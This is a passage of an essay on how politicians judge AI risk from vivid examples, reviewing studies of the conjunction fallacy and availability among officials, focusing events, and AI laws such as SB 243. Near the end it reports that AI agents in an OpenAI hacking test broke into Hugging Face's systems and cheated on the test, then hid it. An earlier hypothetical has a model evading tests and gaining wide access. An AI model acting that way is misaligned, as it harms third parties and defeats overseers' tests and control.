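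The 1983 paper itself provides some of the best evidence for this. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a health survey had suffered a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had suffered one. Sixty-five percent of the students gave the narrower group the higher figure. When the question was how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent made that mistake. That share fell to 11 percent among students who also estimated how many of the men were over 55.

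Kahneman and Hertwig later ran joint experiments to settle the dispute, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as arbiter, and got mixed results. Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues repeated their test with 1,032 people in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias* (2021). Each person estimated how many of 100 people like Linda fitted one description. The average was about 10 for "bank tellers" and 19 for "bank tellers and feminists". Changing the second description to "bank tellers and are feminists", which can't mean the two groups added together, made no real difference. But a parallel problem about James, a rebellious dropout from an artistic family, didn't produce the error. People put the number of Republicans at 18 and the number of Republicans who were also artists at 15 or 16.

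Another explanation is that people take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. Tversky and Kahneman added "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" to the bank teller option, and 57 percent still rated the feminist bank teller as likelier. *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that the forecasters in Istanbul can't have made this mistake, because each group saw only one of the two statements and so had no reason to read "suspension" as "suspension without an invasion".

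People make this error mainly when the added detail fits the description. In *Intuitive moral bias favors the religiously faithful*, a study of how people judge someone who repeatedly helps others, the error rate was 60 percent when the added detail described the helper as religious and 4 percent when it described the helper as an atheist. People who took "and" to mean "or" would have made the error in both cases.

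The objection is right that format matters, and this is a good reason to present a fraud detector's record as counts of people. But people can still make the conjunction error when a problem is stated as a frequency. The heart-attack question worked well when the same person estimated both groups and could notice that one was inside the other. In the repeated Linda experiment, nobody saw both, and stating the problem as a frequency didn't help. A policymaker at a hearing usually sees one detailed scenario too, with no bare outcome to compare it with. How often the error happens at hearings is unknown, and Tversky and Kahneman's error rates can't be used to estimate it, because they acknowledged that they had built their problems to produce the error.

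### One scenario and many routes

A detailed scenario can be useful without being likely. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but objected to using them as the main way of estimating odds. The five-step story about the AI model shows where someone could interrupt it, which a vague story would not. Better tests before release would lower the chance of the second step, and limits on access would lower the chance of the third. Halving the chance of any one step halves the chance of the whole story, whether that chance started at 8 percent or 1 percent.

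An outcome can also be likely even when each scenario that leads to it is unlikely. Tversky and Kahneman warned that people who rely on scenarios tend to judge an outcome that needs a chain of likely steps as more probable than an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways. A careful plan seems likely to succeed because each step probably will, but any one of many small mishaps could make it fail. Suppose an AI model could cause serious damage in ten independent ways, each with the same 8 percent chance as the story above. The chance that at least one would happen is about 58 percent, so a policymaker who dismissed the danger because each route was unlikely would be wrong.

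Real routes are seldom independent. If all ten began with the first three steps in the table, their combined chance could not exceed 34 percent, and adding more routes that began the same way would not raise that limit. Whether routes share their early steps can therefore matter more than how many routes people can think of.

Multiplying probabilities can also make a story seem less likely than it is. A sceptic could split the same story into ten steps, give each a reasonable-sounding 75 percent and arrive at 6 percent for the whole. But smaller steps should have higher probabilities, because each covers less of the story and may be nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened. A model that has already evaded its tests and gained wide access to a company's computers may be very likely to succeed at whatever it tries next. Someone who judged that step without assuming the earlier ones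 would underestimate its probability, and therefore the probability of the whole story.

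## Whether politicians and officials judge like everyone else

Most research on availability and representativeness has tested students, online volunteers or other members of the public. The findings matter for AI policy only if politicians and officials judge frequency and likelihood in much the same way. They might do better, since parties and voters selected them, staff read and summarise for them, and a serious misjudgment can end a career. But they work in a hurry on dozens of subjects and can be expert in only a few. Physicians and professional forecasters made the conjunction error, so training alone seems to offer little protection.

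### An experiment with Dutch councillors

Vis and Stolwijk's *In 'A League of Their Own?'* compared 211 elected councillors from 27 of the larger Dutch municipalities with 260 university students. About one in five invited councillors completed the survey.

One question was a Dutch version of the Linda problem, with Linda renamed Vera. Participants ranked three statements by likelihood: that Vera was a bank employee, that she was active in the feminist movement, and that she was both. Of the 186 councillors who answered, 134 (72 percent) ranked the combination above at least one of its parts. Students made this error slightly more often.

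| Ranking, from most to least likely | Councillors | Conjunction error? |
|---|---|---|
| Feminist, both, bank employee | 56 | Yes |
| Bank employee, both, feminist | 41 | Yes |
| Both, then the two parts in either order | 37 | Yes |
| The two parts in either order, then both | 52 | No |

The 72 percent isn't comparable with the 85 percent who chose the feminist bank teller in the original American experiment, because those students chose between two statements instead of ranking three. Four of the six possible rankings count as an error, so people ranking at random would make it 67 percent of the time. The closest equivalent to the American figure is the share of councillors who thought Vera was more likely to be both than to be a bank employee, which was exactly half.

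Still, the councillors were not answering at random. More than half of them put the combination between its two parts, which random ranking would produce only a third of the time. People would do this if they roughly averaged the two probabilities. So the councillors did break a basic rule of probability, but resemblance to a stereotype may not be the main reason, since 41 of them ranked the bank job as most likely and feminism as least likely. (Some of the 41 may have numbered the statements backwards, because their ranking is the exact reverse of the stereotypical one.)

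In two other tests, each councillor saw only one of the two statements, like the forecasters in Istanbul. About half estimated the chance that their municipality would make the headlines of all the major newspapers in the next year. The rest estimated the chance that it would make those headlines because of a terrorist attack on King's Day, a public holiday. An attack was easy to imagine, because a man had driven into the holiday crowd in Apeldoorn in 2009. But councillors rated headlines for any reason as much more likely than headlines about an attack, and so did students. Because the scenario failed in both groups, Stolwijk and Vis suspect that it was a poor test. They may be right, but the failure should still count against their hypothesis, since they would have counted a success as support.

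The other test compared an earthquake in the province of Groningen with any natural disaster in the eastern half of the Netherlands, which includes Groningen. Councillors rated the earthquake as more likely, but the difference was only marginally statistically significant. This may not have been an error. Many Dutch people think of Groningen as the north, and gas extraction causes its earthquakes, so a councillor could reasonably leave them out of "natural disasters in the east".

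The last test was closest to a councillor's ordinary work. Half of the councillors read that 23 people were causing a nuisance in their municipality, about average for its size. The other half read that there were 53, which would be a record. The two groups rated the problem about equally important, at 4.88 and 4.75 out of 6, and set aside the same amount of money on average. Yet when Stolwijk and Vis asked them directly, the councillors agreed that the budget should depend on how many people were causing a nuisance.

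Students did respond to the number, though the gap between the two groups was small. Vis and Stolwijk suggest that budgeting is routine for councillors, so they may have given it less thought. Another possibility is that few people know how many troublemakers a city usually has. A legislator who hears of 15 wrongful arrests, or 150, is in a similar position if they have nothing to compare the figure with.

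Neither time in office nor expertise in a related policy area made a measurable difference to these results. But many councillors did not say how long they had served, so the survey could easily have missed an effect of experience.

### Do politicians rely on remembered cases?

The same survey included three tests of availability, and none showed an effect in either group. The tests were rather indirect, though. One checked whether people would prefer a cheaper policy if they were asked about the budget first. None asked people to judge how common something was from the instances they could remember. Vis and Stolwijk had planned to use the classic problem about the frequency of words, but dropped it after trial runs.

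Vis and Stolwijk found one hint of availability. Students asked to imagine Apeldoorn thought headlines about a terrorist attack were more likely than councillors did for their own municipalities. Vis and Stolwijk attribute the difference to the 2009 attack there. However, students and councillors differ in many other ways, so an experiment to test this explanation would have to ask similar people about Apeldoorn and other municipalities.

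Vis had earlier reviewed the scattered research on political leaders in *Heuristics and Political Elites' Judgment and Decision Making*, and concluded that they use availability and possibly representativeness. Some of the research on representativeness is historical. The political scientist Kurt Weyland argued that so many Latin American governments copied Chile's pension reform because their policymakers took its success as typical of such reforms. Unlike a survey, this kind of evidence concerns real decisions, but it can't show what those governments would have done without the Chilean example.

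*Informed about whom?* (Cruz, 2022) tested this more directly in a pilot study of 290 elected politicians in Chile, ranging from local councillors to members of Congress. They read about a public hospital and rated it from 1 to 10. Some read about one person's bad experience and a complaint rate of 1 percent, while others read about a good experience and a complaint rate of 20 percent.

The politicians rated the hospital with few complaints and a bad story 4.3 on average, and the hospital with many complaints and a good story 6.8. In preliminary results from 960 citizens, the ratings were 4.8 and 6.5, so the story influenced the politicians, if anything, more than the citizens. It influenced politicians who had served for more than four years about as much as it influenced newcomers.

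This is the best evidence here that a single case can outweigh a rate in a politician's judgment. It is limited because only about 11 percent of the politicians contacted gave usable answers, and because the story showed how bad an experience could be, which the complaint rate did not. Politicians may also not have known whether 20 percent was a high complaint rate for a hospital, though they could hardly have thought that 1 percent was worse.

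Cruz also tested memory. Some of the politicians read about one person's experience with a public service, while others read that 30 percent of its users had complained. After a few unrelated questions, they wrote down what they remembered. On a scale from 0 to 2, those who had read the story scored 0.79 on average and those who had read the statistic scored 0.59, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference is in the same direction as in the experiment where stories about products had a more lasting effect than statistics, although the delay here was minutes, not a day. But when politicians chose between two news articles, they were no more likely to pick one with a headline about an individual than one with a general headline.

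### Members of parliament in three countries

Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues (2017) gave several decision problems to sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel. They concluded in *Nonrepresentative Representatives* that politicians were at least as prone to common decision-making errors as other people. The problems did not involve judging likelihood from examples, so the results are only indirect evidence about how politicians respond to AI case studies. However, they do test whether selection and experience produce politicians who reason better in general.

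One of the study's questions was a well-known problem about a disease outbreak, in which people choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble. The outcomes are the same in both versions, but one describes them as lives saved and the other as lives lost. According to the study's *Supporting Materials for “Non-Representative Representatives”*, 41 percent of the politicians chose the gamble when the question was about lives saved and 80 percent when it was about lives lost. Among citizens, the figures were 36 and 71 percent, so the wording changed politicians' answers about as much as citizens'.

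Another problem concerned a government loan scheme that had cost $500 million and had not earned all of it back. The department in charge wanted another $100 million, and 84 percent of politicians voted to provide it, compared with 71 percent of citizens. Sheffer and colleagues see this as spending more because of money already lost.

I am not convinced that past losses drove the politicians' votes. The department projected that the extra spending would recover the missing money as well as the new $100 million, so anyone who believed the projection had a good reason to vote yes. If past losses were driving the decision, support should have risen with the size of the loss, but 86 percent of politicians voted for the extension when $50 million was missing and 81 percent when $200 million was. The result may instead show that politicians trust official projections more than citizens do, which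 may or may not be a weakness.

The researchers also told some of the politicians that an election was a month away and that reporters were asking how they would vote. This made little difference to their answers on the loan scheme. Imagined reporters are a weak substitute for real ones, but the result does not support the hope that public accountability makes politicians reason more carefully.

### Comparing elites with the public

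In a 2022 meta-analysis, the political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected 26 studies that had each run the same experiment on an elite group and on ordinary people. The elites included politicians, civil servants and military officers. He compared how much each of 162 experimental treatments, such as a change of wording, had affected the two groups. The effects differed significantly for 39 treatments, or 24 percent. After he corrected for the false positives that come from running so many tests, only 19 still differed significantly, or 12 percent.

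Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, found that Kertzer's result survived many checks. But they also found a serious problem with concluding that elites and the public respond alike 88 percent of the time. Only 28 of the treatments had a statistically significant effect on the public, and only 30 had one on the elites. If a treatment affects nobody, the two groups will look the same however differently they think. Many of the studies were also small, and a small study can easily miss a real difference.

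Elites and the public responded differently to 43 percent of the 28 treatments that affected the public, and to 63 percent of the 30 that affected elites. These figures probably overstate the gap, because treatments chosen for having worked in one small sample are more likely to be ones whose effects looked large by luck. They also don't show that elites reason better, since a gap can mean that elites were more easily swayed.

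A less noticed result from Guntermann and Lenz is more relevant to judging risk from examples. They removed treatments that did not belong in the comparison and merged similar ones, which left 90. Before they corrected for false positives, 32 of these showed a gap between elites and the public. When they set aside tests of well-established psychological biases, 27 of the remaining 66 showed a gap. So 5 of the 24 tests of familiar biases showed a gap (about 21 percent), compared with 41 percent of the others. The numbers are small, but they suggest that elites are most like other people in the kind of judgment that availability and representativeness affect.

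The evidence makes it reasonable to expect politicians to have these biases too, but not to assume that the percentages found in students apply to them. Policymakers' education and years in office are not enough evidence that they are immune.

### Briefings that changed what legislators did

Politicians can still learn despite having ordinary biases. The political scientist Adam Zelizer tested this in 2015 by working as an unpaid intern for a group of legislators in a southern US state who were interested in veterans' affairs. He prepared briefings on 16 real bills and picked four at random for each of about 75 legislators. Each legislator got a one-page research report on each of the four and about 15 minutes of discussion. Zelizer told Grossmann (2022), in *Policymakers Follow Informed Expertise*, that for every 20 legislators he briefed, about one more co-sponsored one of the bills.

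The effect is modest, but it is a change in public behaviour, which is harder to obtain than a different survey answer. Zelizer chose the bills at random, so he could be fairly sure that the briefings caused the change.

He returned in 2016 to find out whether the information spread. Legislators there worked in shared offices, where their assistants talked all day. Briefing one legislator also made the office-mate more likely to co-sponsor the bill. This effect was about 60 percent as large as that of a direct briefing.

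Zelizer warned against applying that figure to more contested subjects. Bills for veterans are popular with both parties, and one of his examples would have stopped students in military training from losing part of a scholarship. On a heated issue, legislators would already have more information and firmer positions. Some AI bills are probably technical and without an obvious party line, like the scholarship bill, but others are not.

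In the same programme, the political scientist Christian Fong described similar behaviour in the US Congress. He studied members who joined a committee mid-session, when little else was changing. Colleagues who had often co-sponsored a new committee member's bills then voted with that member about four more times per session on the committee's subjects. Fong attributes this to members relying on a like-minded colleague who has had reason to study the subject.

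If this is right, a policymaker's view of AI risk depends partly on what a few better-informed colleagues believe. A colleague who knows how unusual a misleading example was could correct the impression it left, but colleagues could also spread the example to people who never heard the original testimony. Neither Zelizer nor Fong measured whether legislators ended up with more accurate beliefs, so their results can't show which happens more often.

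More accurate beliefs may not change policy. In the Niskanen Center's *Elites misperceive the public*, the political scientist Adam Thal reports that politicians overestimated how many of their constituents were struggling financially, and that correcting the mistake did little to change their opinions. Someone could likewise learn that a harm from AI is rarer than they had thought and still support the same law, perhaps because they think even a few cases are too many.

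### Emails about AI to every state legislature

The largest experiment on how examples of AI reach politicians took place in late 2021, a year before ChatGPT's release. Schiff and Schiff, who direct an AI governance laboratory at Purdue University, worked with a think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislators, inviting them to an online seminar about AI that December.

The researchers assigned the emails at random. Some contained a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams's arrest or an account of growing competition between the United States and China. Others offered expert information with a fact sheet. The control emails just described the think tank and linked to its website. The emails also emphasised either economic and geopolitical competition or social and ethical issues.

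Schiff and Schiff counted how many offices clicked on the linked material, clicked to register for the seminar or attended it. Narratives raised this engagement by 34 percent over the control emails and expert information by 28 percent, according to the abstract of *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. The researchers treat the two as equally effective. Ethical and economic emails also did equally well, regardless of the legislator's party.

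These percentages are relative increases, not shares of legislators. If a hypothetical 10 percent of offices had engaged with the control emails, a 34 percent increase would bring the share to 13.4 percent. Part of the increase may also have occurred because the control emails were dull, since a busy office has little reason to click a link to an organisation's website.

Schiff and Schiff describe narratives as at least as "persuasive" as expert information, but their experiment measured clicks, which show attention rather than belief about risk. One legislator might open the Williams story thinking such arrests happen every week, another thinking this one was a freak accident, and a third looking for a weakness in it. All three would count as engaged. The person who clicked may also have been an assistant. Nobody asked the legislators how likely a wrongful arrest was, before or after they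 read the email, so the experiment can't show whether the story gave them an exaggerated idea of the risk, an accurate one or no idea at all.

The experiment shows that stories influence which AI issues legislators look into, and that experts who offer only facts have no advantage in getting their attention. The response was stronger in states that had not yet passed laws on AI, and in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions. If novelty was part of the appeal, the same emails might be less effective today.

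Statistics can attract politicians' attention too. In *Which information do politicians pay attention to*, researchers emailed party candidates about four weeks before an election, offering a report on climate change or public schools. The emails highlighted statistics about the problem, public concern, the positions of rival parties or media coverage. Candidates were 3.7 percentage points less likely to click when the email highlighted media coverage than when it highlighted statistics. None of the emails told a personal story, so the result doesn't contradict Schiff and Schiff, but it is another reason to doubt that politicians ignore numbers.

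Surveys come closer to measuring what officials think about AI. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025) covers two rounds of a survey, from 2022 and 2023. It also describes an earlier survey of 690 local officials, whose approval of AI varied widely with its use, as the public's does. But a survey of attitudes can't show which examples produced them. To find out, researchers would have to give some legislators the Williams story, others the available figures on searches and arrests, and a third group both. They would then ask all of them how many searches in 100,000 lead to a wrongful arrest, and ask again some weeks later, when a vote might take place.

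## Focusing events: how an incident enters legislation

A well-known incident can lead to a law without changing anyone's estimate of the risk. Reporters may start asking about a harm that some legislators already worried about, and colleagues who ignored those legislators' bill may now vote for it. Political scientists call such an incident a focusing event, meaning a sudden, harmful event that draws the attention of the public and policymakers to a problem at the same time. John Kingdon popularised the idea in his 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Thomas Birkland later defined it more strictly, adding that the event must be fairly rare and its harm concentrated on a particular place or group.

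Kingdon described three processes that run largely independently. People come to see some condition as a problem that government should solve. Specialists develop proposals, often for years. Elections, interest groups and the public mood change what politicians will support. A law becomes likely when someone connects all three.

In Kingdon's account, the proposal usually exists before the event. The event makes a familiar condition look urgent, and someone with a finished proposal presents it as the answer, even if they wrote it for another purpose. If the politics are favourable, they have a limited time to win votes before attention fades. During bargaining, opponents remove what they most dislike and supporters add provisions that suit the event. Kingdon thought an event seldom achieves this alone and has most influence when it confirms an existing worry.

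### Thalidomide and the 1962 drug law

In December 1959 Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings on the high price of medicines in the United States. His 1961 bill would have required companies to license patented drugs to competitors after three years and to prove that new drugs worked. By the early summer of 1962, his opponents on the Senate Judiciary Committee had removed much of what he wanted.

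Thalidomide was a sedative that many pregnant women in Europe and elsewhere took for nausea. It caused severe deformities in more than 10,000 babies. In 1960, an American company applied to sell it in the United States, but Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), kept rejecting the safety evidence as inadequate, and the drug never went on sale there. But the company gave trial tablets to more than 1,000 doctors, and the FDA later knew of 17 affected births in the country.

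The German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide in November 1961, but the disaster had little effect on Kefauver's bill until the *Washington Post* put Kelsey's story on its front page in July 1962. Kefauver's staff had helped bring the story to the paper. The Senate passed a strengthened bill unanimously in August, and President Kennedy signed the final version in October.

| Proposal | Result in 1962 | Fit with thalidomide |
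|---|---|---|
| Companies must license patented drugs to competitors | Dropped | None |
| Companies must prove that a drug works | Became law | Poor, since thalidomide did work as a sedative |
| The FDA must approve a drug before it goes on sale | Became law | Good, since a drug could previously go on sale automatically if the FDA did not object in time |
| Patients in drug trials must normally give consent | Became law | Good, since some women did not know their tablets were experimental |

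The thalidomide disaster, most of which happened abroad, helped to pass a rule about drug effectiveness that Kefauver had proposed before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. The rule may well be a good one, but the disaster was about safety, so it is not evidence for a rule about effectiveness.

### Which disasters changed the agenda

Thalidomide is famous partly because a law followed, so it can't show how often disasters lead to laws. Birkland's research is more useful because he started with lists of disasters and then looked at what Congress discussed afterwards. In his 1997 book *After Disaster*, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents.

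Earthquakes and hurricanes both do enormous damage, but earthquakes led to more discussion of how to prevent harm next time. Birkland explained this by pointing to seismologists and engineers, who had formed an organised community with proposals ready. No comparable group pressed for better hurricane preparation, and Congress mostly discussed relief after hurricanes.

Oil spills had the clearest effect. Congress had argued for well over a decade about who should pay for them when the *Exxon Valdez* ran aground in Alaska in 1989. It passed the Oil Pollution Act the next year. Pictures of oil-covered birds made the harm hard for the industry to deny. By contrast, the harm from the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island was invisible and disputed. Opponents of nuclear power said the accident proved the danger, supporters said the safety systems had worked, and the argument continued much as before.

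If these patterns apply to AI, legislative attention to a harm will depend on how visible it is and who has organised around it, as well as how much damage it does. The harm from the hiring program that quietly rejects qualified applicants would be hard to see, and few people would be organised around it. But Birkland studied a few kinds of disaster in one country, and he drew his explanations partly from the cases they explain.

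### Which events early US AI policy cited

The policy researchers Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas argued in 2021 that high-profile incidents had helped drive shifts in AI policy. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Daniel Schiff found little sign of this in 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had listed as important to its AI strategy. He read about 2,300 pages and labelled the paragraphs that mentioned events, problems or solutions.

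Only 10 of the documents mentioned a protest, scandal or disaster, while 40 mentioned another kind of event, such as a technical advance, a military or geopolitical development, or a computer's victory in a game. These other kinds made up nearly 96 percent of all the events mentioned. Among statistics about problems, 84 percent concerned traditional subjects such as the economy, education and international competition. Schiff was somewhat surprised, because the press had reported heavily on biased facial recognition, sexist hiring software and self-driving car crashes.

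The 96 percent figure has several limitations. It includes warnings from experts, some of which concerned risks. Schiff also defined a focusing event much more loosely than Birkland did, so a company's gradual adoption of AI could count. He did all the labelling himself, and no second reader checked it. Most of the documents came from executive agencies, whose strategies for promoting AI would naturally mention progress and foreign competitors. Robert Williams's arrest became public only in June 2020, near the end of the study period.

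Stix and Maas could therefore be right about legislatures, city councils or companies. Schiff allows that scandals may have influenced legislators or public opinion without appearing in agency documents. But his results count against the idea that reports of harm dominated official thinking about AI in those years. Officials did use examples, but mostly of what AI could do and what other countries were doing with it. Someone who learned about AI from these documents would have been more likely to underestimate its harms than to exaggerate them.

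### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

Two more recent laws have a much clearer connection to particular cases. In October 2023 a classmate of Elliston Berry, a 14-year-old in Texas, used AI to make fake nude images of her from ordinary photographs and shared them on Snapchat. Her family tried for months to get the images removed, and succeeded after Senator Ted Cruz's office contacted the company. In June 2024 Cruz introduced the TAKE IT DOWN Act with Senator Amy Klobuchar, and Berry testified that month at a committee hearing he held in Dallas.

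Kingdon's other two ingredients were also present. Much of the policy work had already been done for earlier bills against sharing real intimate images without consent, which had stalled in Congress. The Senate passed the new bill in December 2024, but the House did not vote on it before the session ended. In 2025 the First Lady, Melania Trump, campaigned for it. The House passed it by 409 votes to 2, and President Trump signed it in May.

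The act makes it a crime to publish, or threaten to publish, intimate images of someone without their consent, including realistic fakes. It also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The removal rule closely fits Berry's case because it addresses the delay her family faced. The criminal provisions go further than her case by also covering real images.

The act does not criminalize merely creating a fake image, and it puts no duties on companies that offer tools for making them. It also does not address fake voices used for fraud or fake videos of politicians. Congress may have had good reasons to keep the law narrow, including free speech. But the act's near-unanimous passage is not evidence that the harms it covers are more common or serious than the ones it leaves out.

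### California's companion-chatbot law

Sewell Setzer, a Florida teenager, died by suicide in 2024 after becoming attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, alleging that it had used addictive design features and inappropriate subject matter to attract her son. She also testified at multiple hearings for SB 243, a California bill on companion chatbots, according to the office of State Senator Steve Padilla, who introduced the bill.

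Official records explicitly connect the bill to the teenager's death. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243* (2025), an analysis written for a hearing that July, includes a statement in which Padilla said the death had made it "evident just how dangerous this technology can be for children". The Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025), which describes the final version of the bill, includes the same statement.

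| Rule | Bill in July 2025 | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on rewards and encouragement that increase use | Yes | Removed |
| A procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts | Yes | Yes |
| Reminders that the chatbot is not human | All users, at the start and every three hours | Every three hours for known minors; for others, a notice if they might be misled |
| Measures against sexually explicit material | No | For known minors |
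| Regular independent audits | Yes | Removed |
| Annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention | Yes | From July 2027 |

The suicide procedure and the rule on sexual material fit Garcia's allegations well. The reminders fit less well, because *The New York Times* reported in 2024 that Setzer had known the chatbot was not a real person. The legislature removed the rule closest to her complaint about addictive design. Senator Padilla's office (2025) still listed the prevention of "addictive engagement patterns" among the bill's benefits in a letter to colleagues on 27 August, but the amended version of 4 September no longer included the rule.

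The bill also left out harms that legislators had read about. The Assembly committee's greatest concern was sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and reinforce dangerous ideas. The committee described a chatbot that had allegedly encouraged a teenager to harm a parent, and a woman with schizophrenia who stopped her medication after ChatGPT reportedly told her she did not have the illness. The final version's safety procedure covers suicide and self-harm, but not violence against others or delusions. How courts interpret "companion chatbot" may determine whether the bill applies to a general-purpose chatbot such as ChatGPT. The bill defines the term by a chatbot's ability to meet a user's "social needs" and includes several exemptions.

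The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposed the bill partly because, it argued, nobody had shown that chatbot addiction was a large enough problem to justify the rule on rewards. A single death can't show how widespread the problem is. The Assembly committee gave a partial measure of exposure, more than 20 million Character.AI users, but neither analysis counted how many users had been harmed. The annual reports could eventually supply some of that missing data, which is partly why the California State Association of Psychiatrists supported the bill.

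The Assembly passed the bill by 59 votes to 1, and the governor approved it on 13 October, according to the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025). Garcia said afterwards that companion chatbots would no longer be able to talk to children about suicide. The law is weaker than that, because it only requires companies to have a procedure for preventing such conversations, and the procedure can fail. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a broader package on children, social media and AI chatbots, according to the Associated Press' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

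### Laws without a disaster and disasters without a law

Some of the most ambitious AI laws passed without a focusing event of the kind they were meant to prevent. California's SB 53 aims to prevent accidents, cybercrimes and other catastrophic outcomes of AI (Winshell 2025, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). Governor Newsom signed it in September 2025, when no AI system had caused such a catastrophe. New York's RAISE Act followed in December. Illinois enacted a similar law, SB 315, in July 2026, and an incident that month almost certainly came too late to influence its text.

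Kingdon's other two processes explain SB 53 fairly well. Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024 and asked a group of experts for recommendations, which gave the legislature a revised proposal that he was more likely to accept. Winshell reports that industry lobbying weakened the proposal further. Expert warnings and laboratory results had already persuaded many legislators that there was a problem. ChatGPT's release in 2022 probably drew more attention to AI than any accident had, but a product launch is not a harmful event, so it does not meet Birkland's definition of a focusing event.

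Legislation does not always follow an incident or require one. San Francisco banned city agencies from using facial recognition in May 2019, before any wrongful arrest like Williams's had become public. A year after his story came out, Congress still had not restricted police use of the technology. In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Arizona. The Senate already had a bill on self-driving cars before it, but never passed it.

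Anyone who studies only the incidents that led to laws will miss cases like these. The mistake is called selecting on the outcome, and it can make an irrelevant feature look important. Suppose there had been 100 well-publicised AI incidents, with these invented results:

| | Led to a law | Led to no law | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents with a named victim | 7 | 63 | 70 |
| Incidents without a named victim | 3 | 27 | 30 |

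One in ten incidents led to a law, whether or not there was a named victim. Seven of the ten incidents that led to laws had a named victim, but named victims were just as common among all the incidents. Someone who examined only those ten might wrongly conclude that a named victim makes a law more likely.

Several fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had repressed their labour movements, and some scholars thought that repression had helped them grow. In 1990, the political scientist Barbara Geddes reported that the connection largely disappeared in a much larger set of developing countries.

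For AI, the same mistake could make advocates too confident that the next tragedy will produce a law. It could also make a harm seem more typical of AI than it is, merely because a legislature acted on it. Policymakers hear about Setzer and Berry again whenever someone explains the laws that followed, but they stop hearing about incidents that led to no law.

### Warning shots and international agreements

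Many people who work on AI governance hope that a warning shot will persuade governments to cooperate. A warning shot is an event that makes an extreme future risk seem real without itself being a global catastrophe. The history of other technologies gives this hope only limited support.

The best example of an incident leading to binding rules is the 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in the Soviet Union. Radioactive fallout crossed into many other countries, and within five months governments had negotiated two binding conventions, one on early notice of nuclear accidents and one on assistance. They moved quickly partly because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed, employed the necessary experts and had the Soviet Union as a member.

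Three Mile Island produced no treaty, but it led the American nuclear industry to set up its own inspection body, which became a model for an international one after Chernobyl. The 2011 Fukushima accident received the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but the main international response was a voluntary action plan. Covid-19 harmed nearly every country, yet governments took until May 2025 to adopt a pandemic agreement.

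The ozone treaty is another apparent success that depended on earlier work. Chemists warned in 1974 that common industrial gases could damage the ozone layer, and industry resisted regulation for a decade. After scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985, countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol within about two years. By then the United Nations had a framework for negotiations, and the chemical company DuPont was developing substitutes it could sell.

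In the successful cases, the cause was clear, the harm crossed borders, and governments had an institution, a workable solution and some political interest in agreeing. These five conditions are plausible, but they come from a handful of famous cases, and almost any list of five could be made to fit so few. The comparison is stronger evidence that a disaster alone is not enough than that these conditions would be sufficient.

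No international body for AI currently has the International Atomic Energy Agency's combination of membership, expertise and authority. Even identifying the cause of an AI incident can be difficult, as one in 2026 showed.

### The Hugging Face breach

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The company had contained the attack but did not know who was responsible. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that five days later OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent.

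The attack had begun inside an OpenAI test of its models' hacking abilities. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in the test and that roughly 700 of them took part in the breach. He also said that agents had cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it. The test became an incident when the agents entered another company's systems without permission. The case is strong evidence that agents can go beyond the limits of a test, but it does not show how often this happens, because nobody has published a count of comparable tests.

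Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow them or shut them down, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Much of the bill probably existed before the announcement, since two days is very little time to write one with a sponsor from each party.

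Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described the draft that became the FRONTIER Act, a broad bill on advanced AI, six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the breach. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought in August to add language on containing AI models because of the incident. In 1962, supporters of the pending drug bill similarly adapted it to a new disaster.

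In September Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation and Senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI called the incident a warning about increasingly capable AI and said it had published a detailed report, according to ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI* (2026). The breach was then the central example at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Liu's *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, said, "These are our warning shots." Senator Andy Kim worried that many other incidents might never become public.

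The hearing also showed that senators can agree on a case and still disagree about the remedy. Hawley wanted companies to pay for damage their systems cause. Senators Gary Peters and Joni Ernst feared that slowing down would help China, while Senator Ruben Gallego doubted that China's government would tolerate uncontrolled AI agents.

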